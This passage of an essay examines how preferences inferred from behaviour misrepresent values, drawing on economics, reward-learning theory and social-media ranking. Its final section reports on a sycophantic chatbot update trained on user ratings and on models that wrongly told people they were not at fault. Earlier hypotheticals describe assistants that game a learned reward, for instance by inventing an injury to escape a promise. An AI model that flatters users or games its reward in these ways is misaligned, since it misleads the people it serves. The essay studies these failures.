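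If the ratings took into account everything that mattered, the people who helped with the furniture also fit this definition. Messerli and Reuter think it would be very odd to call them weak-willed, and describe them as strong-willed instead. Davidson discusses a related case in which a man gets out of bed to brush his teeth from a sense of duty, although he judges that staying in bed would be better. Messerli and Reuter point out that this man sees something absurd in what he is doing, whereas somebody who keeps a promise usually thinks they have good reason to.

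The word "better" in Davidson's definition is as ambiguous as "prefer". A woman may judge that going to the lake would be better for her, but that helping is the better thing to do. If she then helps, she is acting on her judgement. She is weak-willed in helping only if she thinks that, after taking her promise into account, she ought to go to the lake.

Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) distinguishes what a person values, meaning what they judge worth doing or having, from what moves them to act. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in it. When someone acts from weakness of will, something other than their values moves them, so an observer should discount the choice as evidence of those values. The observer should give weight to choices made from commitment, in which a person acts on their values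 against their own comfort or advantage.

Suppose two of the people who chose to help, Anna and Ben, each rated the lake 9 and the furniture 6. Anna thinks she should keep her word. Ben thinks the agreement was too casual to bind him, but he dreads calling to cancel. Both would go to the lake if the colleague found other helpers. But if they could cancel by text message without explaining, Ben would go to the lake and Anna would still move the furniture.

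Watson's contrast works less well when a person's judgement is mistaken about what they care for. Huck Finn judges that he ought to give Jim up, so on Davidson's definition he is weak-willed when he protects Jim. Yet his lasting concern for Jim is good evidence that he values him. An observer therefore cannot infer what a person values just by checking which choice agreed with their stated judgement.

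### Rewriting rules as preferences

An economist could reply to Sen that any moral rule can be turned into a preference by counting a breach of the rule as a bad outcome. Philosophers call this consequentialising, after consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. The man with the ladder would then have a reward function that subtracts 10 when he breaks a promise. In "Structures of Normative Theories" (1993), James Dreier argued that this technique can represent almost any moral view, as long as the ranking of outcomes can differ between people.

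The rewriting preserves the man's choices and lets a researcher use the ordinary mathematics of utility and probability. But it omits his reason for acting, which matters once an AI assistant uses the reward function to act for him in new situations.

The programmer has to decide whose broken promises count. If everyone's count, the assistant will break one of the man's promises to stop two strangers from breaking theirs. He would probably object that his promise was his to keep. If only the man's count, the assistant will break one this week to prevent him from breaking two next month. It might also steer him away from making promises, since he can't break a promise he hasn't made. The programmer could avoid these results by penalising only a promise that the man is breaking now. But the assistant could still invent an injury so that the neighbour releases the man from his promise, because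 then no promise is broken. All of these reward functions fit what the man did on Saturday.

The size of the penalty is also a problem. His choice shows only that the penalty is greater than the inconvenience. If the penalty is finite, enough money will outweigh it. If it is infinite, the slightest risk of breaking a promise outweighs everything else, so the assistant will send him out on Friday night in case something delays him on Saturday. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a similar difficulty for absolute moral rules in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006).

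Most people think some reasons justify breaking a promise and others do not. The man would break his to take an injured child to hospital, but he might think it wrong even to consider breaking it for a fee. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz describes a promise as giving a person a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The man's promise excludes his convenience and profit from consideration, but not the child's injury. A programmer could write a separate number for each case, but the assistant could not use those numbers to decide what to do about a kind of reason the programmer had not listed.

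Some moral views can't be rewritten in this way. Campbell Brown argues in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that no consequentialist theory can represent a view that allows moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Suppose the man has carelessly promised the ladder to two neighbours for the same morning. He may think that whatever he does, he will wrong one of them and owe that neighbour an apology. A reward function gives at least one of his options the highest score. An assistant that has taken that option has no reason to apologise afterwards, unless the function also rewards apologies.

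### When an offer of money hardens a refusal

Economists often measure how much people value something by asking how much money they would accept to give it up. This method assumes that a higher offer makes people more likely to agree. In "The Cost of Price Incentives" (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee report a case where offering money made people less likely to agree. They asked about 300 residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility nearby, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they added an offer of thousands of dollars a year in compensation, only 24.6 percent said yes. They then raised the offer for those who had refused it, and only one person changed their mind.

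Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the log-odds of accepting fell from +0.03 to −1.12 when residents were offered money. An observer who treated the money as a feature of the proposal would infer that payment lowered the proposal's utility by 1.15. But the residents presumably did not dislike money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee suggest that many had been willing to accept the facility out of civic duty, and that payment removed this reason. The offer might also have made the facility seem more dangerous, but few residents said they took it that way.

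Psychologists use the term sacred values for things that people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. In "Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict" (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added money or another material benefit. Among participants who treated the issue as sacred, the added benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition. Opposition fell when the other side also made a symbolic sacrifice of something it held sacred.

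The response to the symbolic sacrifices suggests that these participants cared about whether the other side recognised what they were giving up, and a cash offer could make that recognition seem absent. The response also counts against two conclusions that an observer might draw from the material offers alone, that the participants were irrational or that no deal could move them. However, the deals were hypothetical, so participants gave up no money by refusing, and they may have wanted to appear firm.

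In "The Price of Your Soul" (2012), Gregory Berns and colleagues let participants earn up to $100 in real money by signing a statement that contradicted one of their personal values. For some values, participants refused to sign at any price offered. Brain scans showed more activity for those values in areas that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules. This fits the idea that people were following a rule rather than weighing a price, though the same areas also do other things. Someone who refuses $100 might also accept $100,000.

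Even considering a trade can seem wrong. In "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who must decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants judged him more harshly if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two boys' lives, they thought better of him if he deliberated for longer. People may refuse to deliberate at all about the values they hold most firmly, so an observer who gives more weight to slow decisions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, could underestimate those values.

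An AI system that negotiates for someone could make a similar mistake. Suppose a widow refuses $5,000 for her husband's wedding ring. A system that takes her refusal to mean the price was too low will offer $8,000, then $12,000, and each offer may offend her more. If she then sells at $20,000 because she needs to pay for her daughter's operation, the system will record $20,000 as the ring's value. It would then treat selling her own wedding ring for $21,000 as acceptable.

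## Choices that depend on the alternatives and on other people's intentions

A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the bowl, so she takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The guest is one of his examples. Call taking nothing x, taking the first apple y and taking the second apple z, and write C for what she chooses from a menu:

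$$C(\{x, y\}) = x \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = y$$

Her choice from the shorter menu reveals a preference for nothing over the apple, but her choice from the longer menu reveals the opposite, because she could still have taken nothing. This reversal violates the weak axiom, yet her behaviour is reasonable. A guest who takes the largest slice of cake she can without taking the largest on the plate also violates the axiom. She takes the small slice when the only other one is medium, but the medium slice when there is also a large one.

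Economists call this menu-dependence, and the Boltzmann choice rule cannot represent it because the rule keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is available. Suppose the guest leaves a single apple nine times out of ten. If the host adds another apple just like it, the rule predicts that she will still take nothing nine times out of eleven, but she would nearly always take an apple.

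A menu can also change a choice by giving the person information. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This person's ranking of outcomes is stable. They prefer tea in a house without drugs to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with drugs. The offer of cocaine changes only their belief about the house. The dinner guest, by contrast, learns nothing from the second apple, which matters to her because she can now take an apple without taking the last one.

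### Giving, taking and not knowing

In a dictator game, one participant, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Researchers can keep the amount of money the same, change the alternatives, and see whether dictators choose differently.

People in a dictator game can be very consistent when only the price of giving changes. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger under eight or more different budgets. A token was worth three points to the dictator or one to the stranger in one budget, and one to the dictator or two to the stranger in another. Only 18 students broke the axioms of revealed preference, 15 of them trivially, while 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random broke the axioms over the eight budgets. A utility function therefore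 fits the choices of more than 98 percent of the real students, though not the same function for everyone. About 23 percent kept everything, 14 percent always made the two payoffs equal, and 6 percent gave each token to whoever would get more from it.

These students could give or keep money but could not take any from the stranger. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, added the option to take. Both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide.

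| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 6% | $1.00 taken |

A fixed ranking of the final payoffs cannot easily explain the fall from 71 to 35 percent. Anyone who gives when taking is impossible ranks some gift above doing nothing. If they can also take a dollar, they might do that instead, but they have no reason to do nothing, because the gift they prefer is still available. So a fixed ranking could explain the fall only if more than a third of dictators preferred taking a dollar to giving, and giving to doing neither, which is an odd ranking that few people have.

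List suggests that the available options change what people think is expected of them. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks fairly decent when they can also take. Even when they could take, most dictators did not choose the most selfish option, and when both players had earned their money, two-thirds neither gave nor took. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that an option to take could reverse dictators' generosity. He thinks the gifts are probably an artefact of the experiment, in which participants respond to cues about what the researcher wants. If so, a gift in the laboratory is weak evidence of how much the dictator cares about the stranger.

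A more recent experiment measured what dictators thought the stranger expected of them. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found that the option to take reduced the share of givers from 64 to 42 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When dictators could only give, they thought the stranger expected to receive about 25 units of the experiment's currency, but when they could also take, they thought the stranger expected to lose about 17. In other versions, the stranger first chose whether to enter the game, much as a person chooses whether to ask for help. The share of givers then fell only from 50 to 43 percent, but the experiment was too small to show that this drop was smaller than the first. The dictators' beliefs support List's explanation. If it is right, many dictators want to meet a stranger's expectations or are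 afraid of falling short of them, and an observer should not record this as concern for the stranger's welfare.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, let dictators avoid learning how their choice would affect the stranger. Spiekermann (2013) describes the design in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. In the ordinary version, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger, and $5 each. About 74 percent chose $5 each. In the other version, dictators still knew which option gave them $6 and which gave them $5, but there was a 50 percent chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, so the $6 option might give the stranger $5. Dictators could click once, for free, to see the stranger's actual payoffs. Some 44 percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6.

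Someone who cares about both payoffs should always click, since clicking is free and may show that taking the $6 hurts nobody. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the preference for fairness in such games can be illusory. Spiekermann mentions another possibility, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. A person could sincerely hold this lenient norm.

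Wilful ignorance of this kind is common. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 45 percent of 3,332 participants avoided the information, with rates from 16 to 73 percent. Some of those who avoided it may just have been inattentive, since fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to know. But people readily click to find out when ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice, which suggests that many of the others want the excuse. They resemble the supermarket shoppers who gave when a bell ringer asked them but used another door when they could. An observer who sees only the dictators who had full information will conclude that most people would pay a dollar to give a stranger four, but many of the same people might pay nothing if they could avoid finding out how their choice affects the stranger.

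### Refusing an unfair offer

In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject low ones.

Responders' answers depend on what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) studied an offer of 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and varied the proposer's only alternative.

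| The proposer's alternative (proposer / responder) | Responders who rejected 8 / 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 44% |
| 2 / 8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10 / 0 | 9% |

The responder faced the same two options with the same payoffs every time, so a reward function that depends only on the payoffs must predict the same rejection rate in every row. But under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the utility of rejecting minus that of accepting is −0.2 when the proposer could have split the points equally, and −2.3 when the proposer could have kept everything. Responders apparently judge the proposer's intentions by the alternatives the proposer had. Some also seem to dislike the unequal division itself, since 18 percent rejected it when the proposer had no choice.

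Responders may reject the offer because they are angry with someone who could have been fair. Or they may hold a norm that people should not claim more than a fair share when they can avoid it, and that anyone who does should end up worse off. Both explanations fit the table. The procedure gives some support to the norm explanation, because responders had to say how they would answer each possible offer before they received one. They had no actual offer to be angry about, though they could imagine how they would feel.

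In "Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior" (2005), Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser let some responders send the proposer a written message along with their decision. These responders rejected about a third of offers of 20 percent of the money or less, compared with about 60 percent among responders who could not send a message. This suggests that people sometimes reject an offer to express their anger, and do not need to if they can express it in words. But a rebuke is also a punishment, so the result could also come from responders who want to uphold a norm and can do so by telling the proposer that the offer was shameful while still taking the money.

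"Let Me Sleep on It" (2011), by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, provides better evidence for anger. Responders accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they answered at once, but 60 to 80 percent when they had to wait about ten minutes. Anger can easily fade in ten minutes, but beliefs about fairness are unlikely to change much in that time. However, Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg (2001) found that waiting an hour made no difference, so the effect may depend on how researchers arrange the delay.

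Anger and a norm of fairness probably both affect what responders do. The norm explains why they find the same 2 points insulting in one game and generous in another, and anger explains much of their willingness to give up money to punish the proposer. A responder who accepts the offer after waiting ten minutes may still think it was unfair. The delay has changed how much they will give up to punish the proposer, so the observer should be more confident that the responder values fair treatment than that they think punishment is worth the money.

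### Causing no harm and causing less

People also treat a harm differently when every alternative does some harm. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, report six studies with 2,152 participants. In one, some participants imagined choosing between feeding 100 families without damaging the rain forest and feeding 500 by razing an acre of it. Others chose between feeding 100 families by razing one acre and feeding 500 by razing two. In both cases, razing one more acre would feed 400 more families, but about 46 percent of the first group chose to raze the additional acre, compared with 78 percent of the second.

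The pattern also appeared when money was at stake. American voters could choose to have the researchers donate either $2 to a group supporting their own party and nothing to the other side, or $4 to their own side and $1 to the other. Only 35 percent chose the larger donations. When both options gave the other side an extra $2, 68 percent chose the larger donations. The researchers made the donations chosen by participants who won a raffle.

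Berman and Kupor conclude that the wish to cause no harm differs from the wish to cause less. An observer who assumed that every acre matters equally would misjudge these people. But their choices do not break the weak axiom, because the two menus have no pair of options in common. A fixed utility function can fit the choices if it gives more weight to losing the first acre than to losing the second. With β = 1, the log-odds of razing the extra acre rise from −0.16 for the first acre to +1.29 for the second, so the loss of the first must weigh 1.45 more.

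Berman and Kupor offer the less flattering explanation that people who have to break a principle want the breach to be worth it. They compare this to spending more money to justify what one has already spent, which most economists consider a mistake. If people care especially about not causing harm themselves, an observer should count that among their values, but if they are trying to justify a loss they cannot avoid, the observer might correct for it. Participants who had to cause some harm said they cared more about getting enough benefit from it, but this fits both explanations.

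In one of the studies, about three-quarters of participants said that cutting down rain forest was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. But 42 percent of them chose to cut down an acre in return for four more water-treatment plants when they could have avoided any damage, and 67 percent did when they could not. Among the other participants, the figures were 68 and 74 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. Many people who say "no matter how great the benefits" seem to mean that they are strongly reluctant, not that they would never do it.

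Some effects of the menu are much harder to defend. Suppose a health official prefers a programme that saves the most lives to one that saves fewer but reaches poorer villages. A colleague then adds a third proposal that resembles the programme for poorer villages but is worse in every respect. The official now prefers the programme for poorer villages. Psychologists call this an attraction effect, and the inferior proposal a decoy. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, found attraction effects in three sets of experiments on ethical decisions, even when they compared choices by the same person.

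If x is the programme that saves the most lives, y the one for poorer villages and z the decoy, the official, like the dinner guest, chooses x from the shorter menu and y from the longer one. The guest switches because taking the last apple would be rude, but a bad proposal that nobody chooses has no bearing on which of the other two is better. Hao and Lewis think the effect may come from a sensible way of making decisions with limited mental resources. That could excuse the official's choice, but it would not make the decoy a reason to help the poorer villages.

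### Explaining choices by their reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List set out a theory that can express the difference between the guest and the official. In "Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence" (2016), they describe each option by its properties. Some properties belong to the option alone, such as being an apple, and others depend on the menu, such as being the last apple. Only some of these properties motivate the person in a given situation. The person then chooses the option whose motivating properties come highest in a fixed ranking. The guest's ranking is

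$$\{\text{apple}\} \succ \{\,\} \succ \{\text{apple, last one}\}$$

where the empty brackets stand for taking nothing. This ranking produces both of her choices.

The guest always cares about the same properties, but one of them, whether she would be taking the last apple, depends on the menu. The official's case may be different, because the decoy may draw attention to poverty and so change which properties motivate the choice. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory allows for both kinds of menu-dependence. An observer can treat the guest's concern about the last apple as part of what she values, but should be more wary of doing the same when the menu changes what somebody cares about. Such a change is not always a mistake, since a new option can remind people of something important they had overlooked.

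Properties also let an observer predict choices from new menus. If the guest dislikes taking the last of anything, she will leave the last biscuit too. But the observer has to find out which property matters. She might leave a lone apple because she does not want to deprive other guests, or because she suspects that everyone else has rejected it. If she takes the apple after the host mentions a crate of them in the kitchen, she was probably thinking of the other guests.

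### Describing the options more finely

Economists can keep an ordinary utility function by describing the guest's options in more detail. Taking nothing might be worth 0 to her, taking one of two apples 1, and taking the last apple −1. Her choices now fit a single ranking because taking one of two apples and taking the last apple count as different options. The same method works for the ultimatum game if accepting 2 points from someone who could have offered 5 counts as a different outcome from accepting 2 points from someone whose only alternative was to offer 0.

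Bossert and Suzumura prefer to leave the descriptions unchanged and remove any option that a norm forbids. The observer then compares what the person chose only with the options the norm allowed. When the guest leaves the last apple, the observer learns nothing about whether she likes apples, since she was not free to take it. This approach is sensible if she would never take the last apple. If she would take it after missing lunch and dinner, it is more accurate to treat the norm as something she weighs against her hunger than as a prohibition.

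Redescribing options without limits can make any behaviour fit a utility function. Suppose an observer describes every option by the whole menu it came from, so that "the programme for poorer villages" becomes "the programme for poorer villages when a worse version of it was also available". No option then appears on more than one menu, so no choice can contradict another. The observer can give a utility of 1 to whatever the person chose from each menu and 0 to everything else, as in the account on which Ruth, the invented donor, wants to do exactly what she does. This utility function predicts nothing about new menus, because every option on them is new. Bossert and Suzumura's method also needs a limit, because an observer could invent a norm that forbids everything except what the person chose. They don't restrict where the norms come from, though they don't claim that every set of norms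 is a good one.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. No ranking of the three options fits these choices. If it is rational to mind being a coward, however, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his choices are consistent. The same test allows an outcome to be described as "the last apple" but not as "the programme with a worse version beside it".

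Broome's limit works only if the observer already has a view about what it is rational to care about, and choices cannot supply that normative assumption. Keeping whichever descriptions best predict new choices does not remove the need for it. Attraction effects are regular enough that the presence of a decoy could predict the official's choices as well as the number of apples predicts the guest's. Good predictions show that something influences a person's choices, but guilt, hunger and sad films do that too, so prediction alone cannot show what it is rational to care about.

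### What a reward function cannot express

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer faces the same problem when deciding what counts as a situation. Most methods look for a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the person got there. Such a function cannot represent some ordinary rules.

Suppose a father buys one ice cream on Saturday and one on Sunday. He wants each of his two children, Leo and Mia, to get one, but does not mind who goes first. Write r for the reward of giving the ice cream to Leo (L) or Mia (M) on each day. Whatever the rewards are,

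$$[r_{Sat}(L) + r_{Sun}(M)] + [r_{Sat}(M) + r_{Sun}(L)] = [r_{Sat}(L) + r_{Sun}(L)] + [r_{Sat}(M) + r_{Sun}(M)]$$

The left side adds up the scores of the two fair weekends, and the right side adds up the scores of the two weekends on which one child gets both ice creams. Both sides contain the same four numbers, so they are always equal. The two fair weekends therefore cannot both score higher than both unfair ones, because the left side would then be larger. Giving Sunday's rewards less weight changes both sides equally, so they remain equal.

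In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example with the same structure, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two situations. They prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of actions. Another of their examples is the instruction to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward function can express this instruction. If going north all the way and going east all the way are both optimal, then so is any policy that goes north on some squares and east on others.

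Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, at least some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. Random tasks may not resemble human values, so this does not show how often the problem arises for people. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. But the method requires a full description of the task, which is what the observer in IRL is trying to discover.

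If the father tosses a coin to decide who goes first, Leo gets the ice cream on half of all Saturdays and half of all Sundays. Even after years of watching, an observer who considers each day separately would wrongly conclude that the father does not care who gets it. An assistant that acted on this conclusion by choosing a child at random each day would give both ice creams to the same child on half of all weekends.

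The observer can solve the problem by adding Saturday's choice to the description of Sunday. The reward function can then give 1 for choosing the other child on Sunday and 0 for choosing the same child again. Similarly, the description of the dinner guest's choice has to include the number of apples, the responder's has to include what the proposer could have offered, and the description for the man who returned his neighbour's ladder has to include his promise. Somebody has to know that each of these facts matters before the method can learn how much it matters. Another solution is to use several reward functions at once. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this works for almost any set of policies that do not involve chance.

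Including the whole history in every situation would make the father's values harder to infer. If he bought one ice cream a day for 30 days, there would be more than a billion possible histories, and the observer would see only one of them. Because no situation would ever occur twice, a reward function could also fit any behaviour, just as a utility function can when each option's description includes the whole menu.

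Even a complete record of people's choices would leave out what they would have done in situations that never arose. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can score one policy above another if the two differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Suppose two men return their borrowed ladders on time, but one would have broken his promise if someone had offered him $50 to use the ladder that day. If nobody makes that offer, both men earn the same total reward, although only the man who would have kept his promise has the commitment Sen describes.

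## What AI systems learn from emotionally driven choices

A company sells a smart pantry that watches what people eat and reorders it. One customer cannot leave an open bag of Doritos alone, so he has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry records that he finishes every bag and starts to order large ones. Its predictions are accurate because he eats whatever arrives, but he now eats far more Doritos than he wants to.

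In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use this example to describe a common difficulty in machine learning. Designers often want to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but have data only on behaviour, so they have to infer the mental state from the behaviour. Similarly, a submarine crew works out how far away an object is from the time an echo takes to return. The crew can do this because they know from physics how fast sound travels in water. Designers need a psychological theory to do the same, and more data about behaviour cannot replace it, just as it could not for Ruth, the invented donor.

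Engineers can easily miss a failure like the pantry's, because they usually test such a system by how well it predicts behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues that looked for this kind of failure. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. It ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower in India, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. Yet when the researchers asked, users valued posts from both groups equally.

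Users may have given the answer that sounded unprejudiced. But Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from a more deliberate choice, did not show the same bias as Feed, and time pressure increased bias in a laboratory experiment. These results suggest that Feed had learned partly from hasty reactions that users would not endorse.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how this happens even when a company only wants to please its users. They treat a person reading posts as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the person reads the next one without deciding to. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, anticipating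 what the impulsive self will do.

Let v be the average value of a post to the reflective self, and W the value of spending the same time on something else. After each post, the reflective self is still interested with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. Once the reflective self has had enough, the person therefore reads another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. The expected number of posts T and the expected net benefit S are

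$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, the person stays away, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose that for Nadia, an invented user, v is 1.5 and W is 1. The company tries out different kinds of posts:

| Posts | p | Posts she wants | Posts she reads | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
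| Posts that interest her for longer | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts that are hard to stop reading | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Posts that are even harder to stop reading | 0.85 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When Nadia's sessions grow from 10 posts to 14, the company cannot tell from their length whether she is better off by 2 or worse off by 4. If it then makes the posts even harder to stop reading, her sessions grow to 15 posts and she gains nothing from them. If they become any harder to stop reading, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. They suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media abruptly delete their accounts.

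Nadia can benefit from posts that are hard to stop reading. Suppose v rises by the same amount as p. She is then best off when p is 0.68, where she reads about 12 posts and gains 9.7. A company that maximises engagement will keep raising p to 0.93, where she reads about 24 posts and gains nothing. Engagement can also be misleading when no impulse is involved, for example if a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have taught her as much.

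These results show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. They also depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That is reasonable for eating crisps, but a calm plan is not always the better guide to what someone values. If Nadia plans to read for ten minutes but reads for an hour because a friend's account of being ill has moved her, an observer who trusts only the plan will count the extra 50 minutes as wasted.

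### Anger on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what people said they wanted. The ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten the ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two sets matters because some people choose to follow angry accounts. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a mixed order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

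The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and readers said they felt worse about those opponents afterwards. But across all tweets, the ranked ones also made readers a little happier.

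Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement. So for political tweets, a ranking that holds people's attention gave them less of what they said they wanted than date order did. The evidence is indirect because Milli and colleagues compared people's answers with a ranking that predicts engagement, not with what the same people did when they saw each tweet. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

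The researchers then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

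On Facebook, people's answers were more even-handed about race and religion than their engagement was. On Twitter, their answers favoured their own political side more than the engagement ranking did. Milli and colleagues infer that political loyalty is partly deliberate and does not just disappear when people stop to think. An observer still has to work out what the loyalty expresses, because one reader may think her opponents' views do harm and deserve no audience, while another just enjoys hearing that he is right.

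### Replying to what one objects to

A study of the same site, now called X, used people's values in place of their opinions of single posts. In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recorded how important 715 American users considered each of 19 values, such as caring and tradition. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then measured how well the two matched, on a scale from 1 for the same order of importance to −1 for the reverse. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30. Other scores differed by party:

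| Posts that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| the participant reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| the participant liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| the participant replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| X's ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. A repeat of the study again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a slight match for Republicans. The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, the labelled engagement data came from just 149 participants, and no experiment has tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

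If the explanation is right, the ranking is based on a misreading of good evidence. Suppose a nurse who values caring for others writes a furious reply to a post that mocks the sick. Her anger reveals a lot about her values, but the ranking counts her reply as a sign that she wants to see such posts. It would be more sensible to conclude that she values what the post attacked.

### Flattering advice

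Users' ratings can mislead chatbot developers in a similar way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

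OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

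Experiments give better evidence that people rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models told an average of 51 percent of them that they were not at fault.

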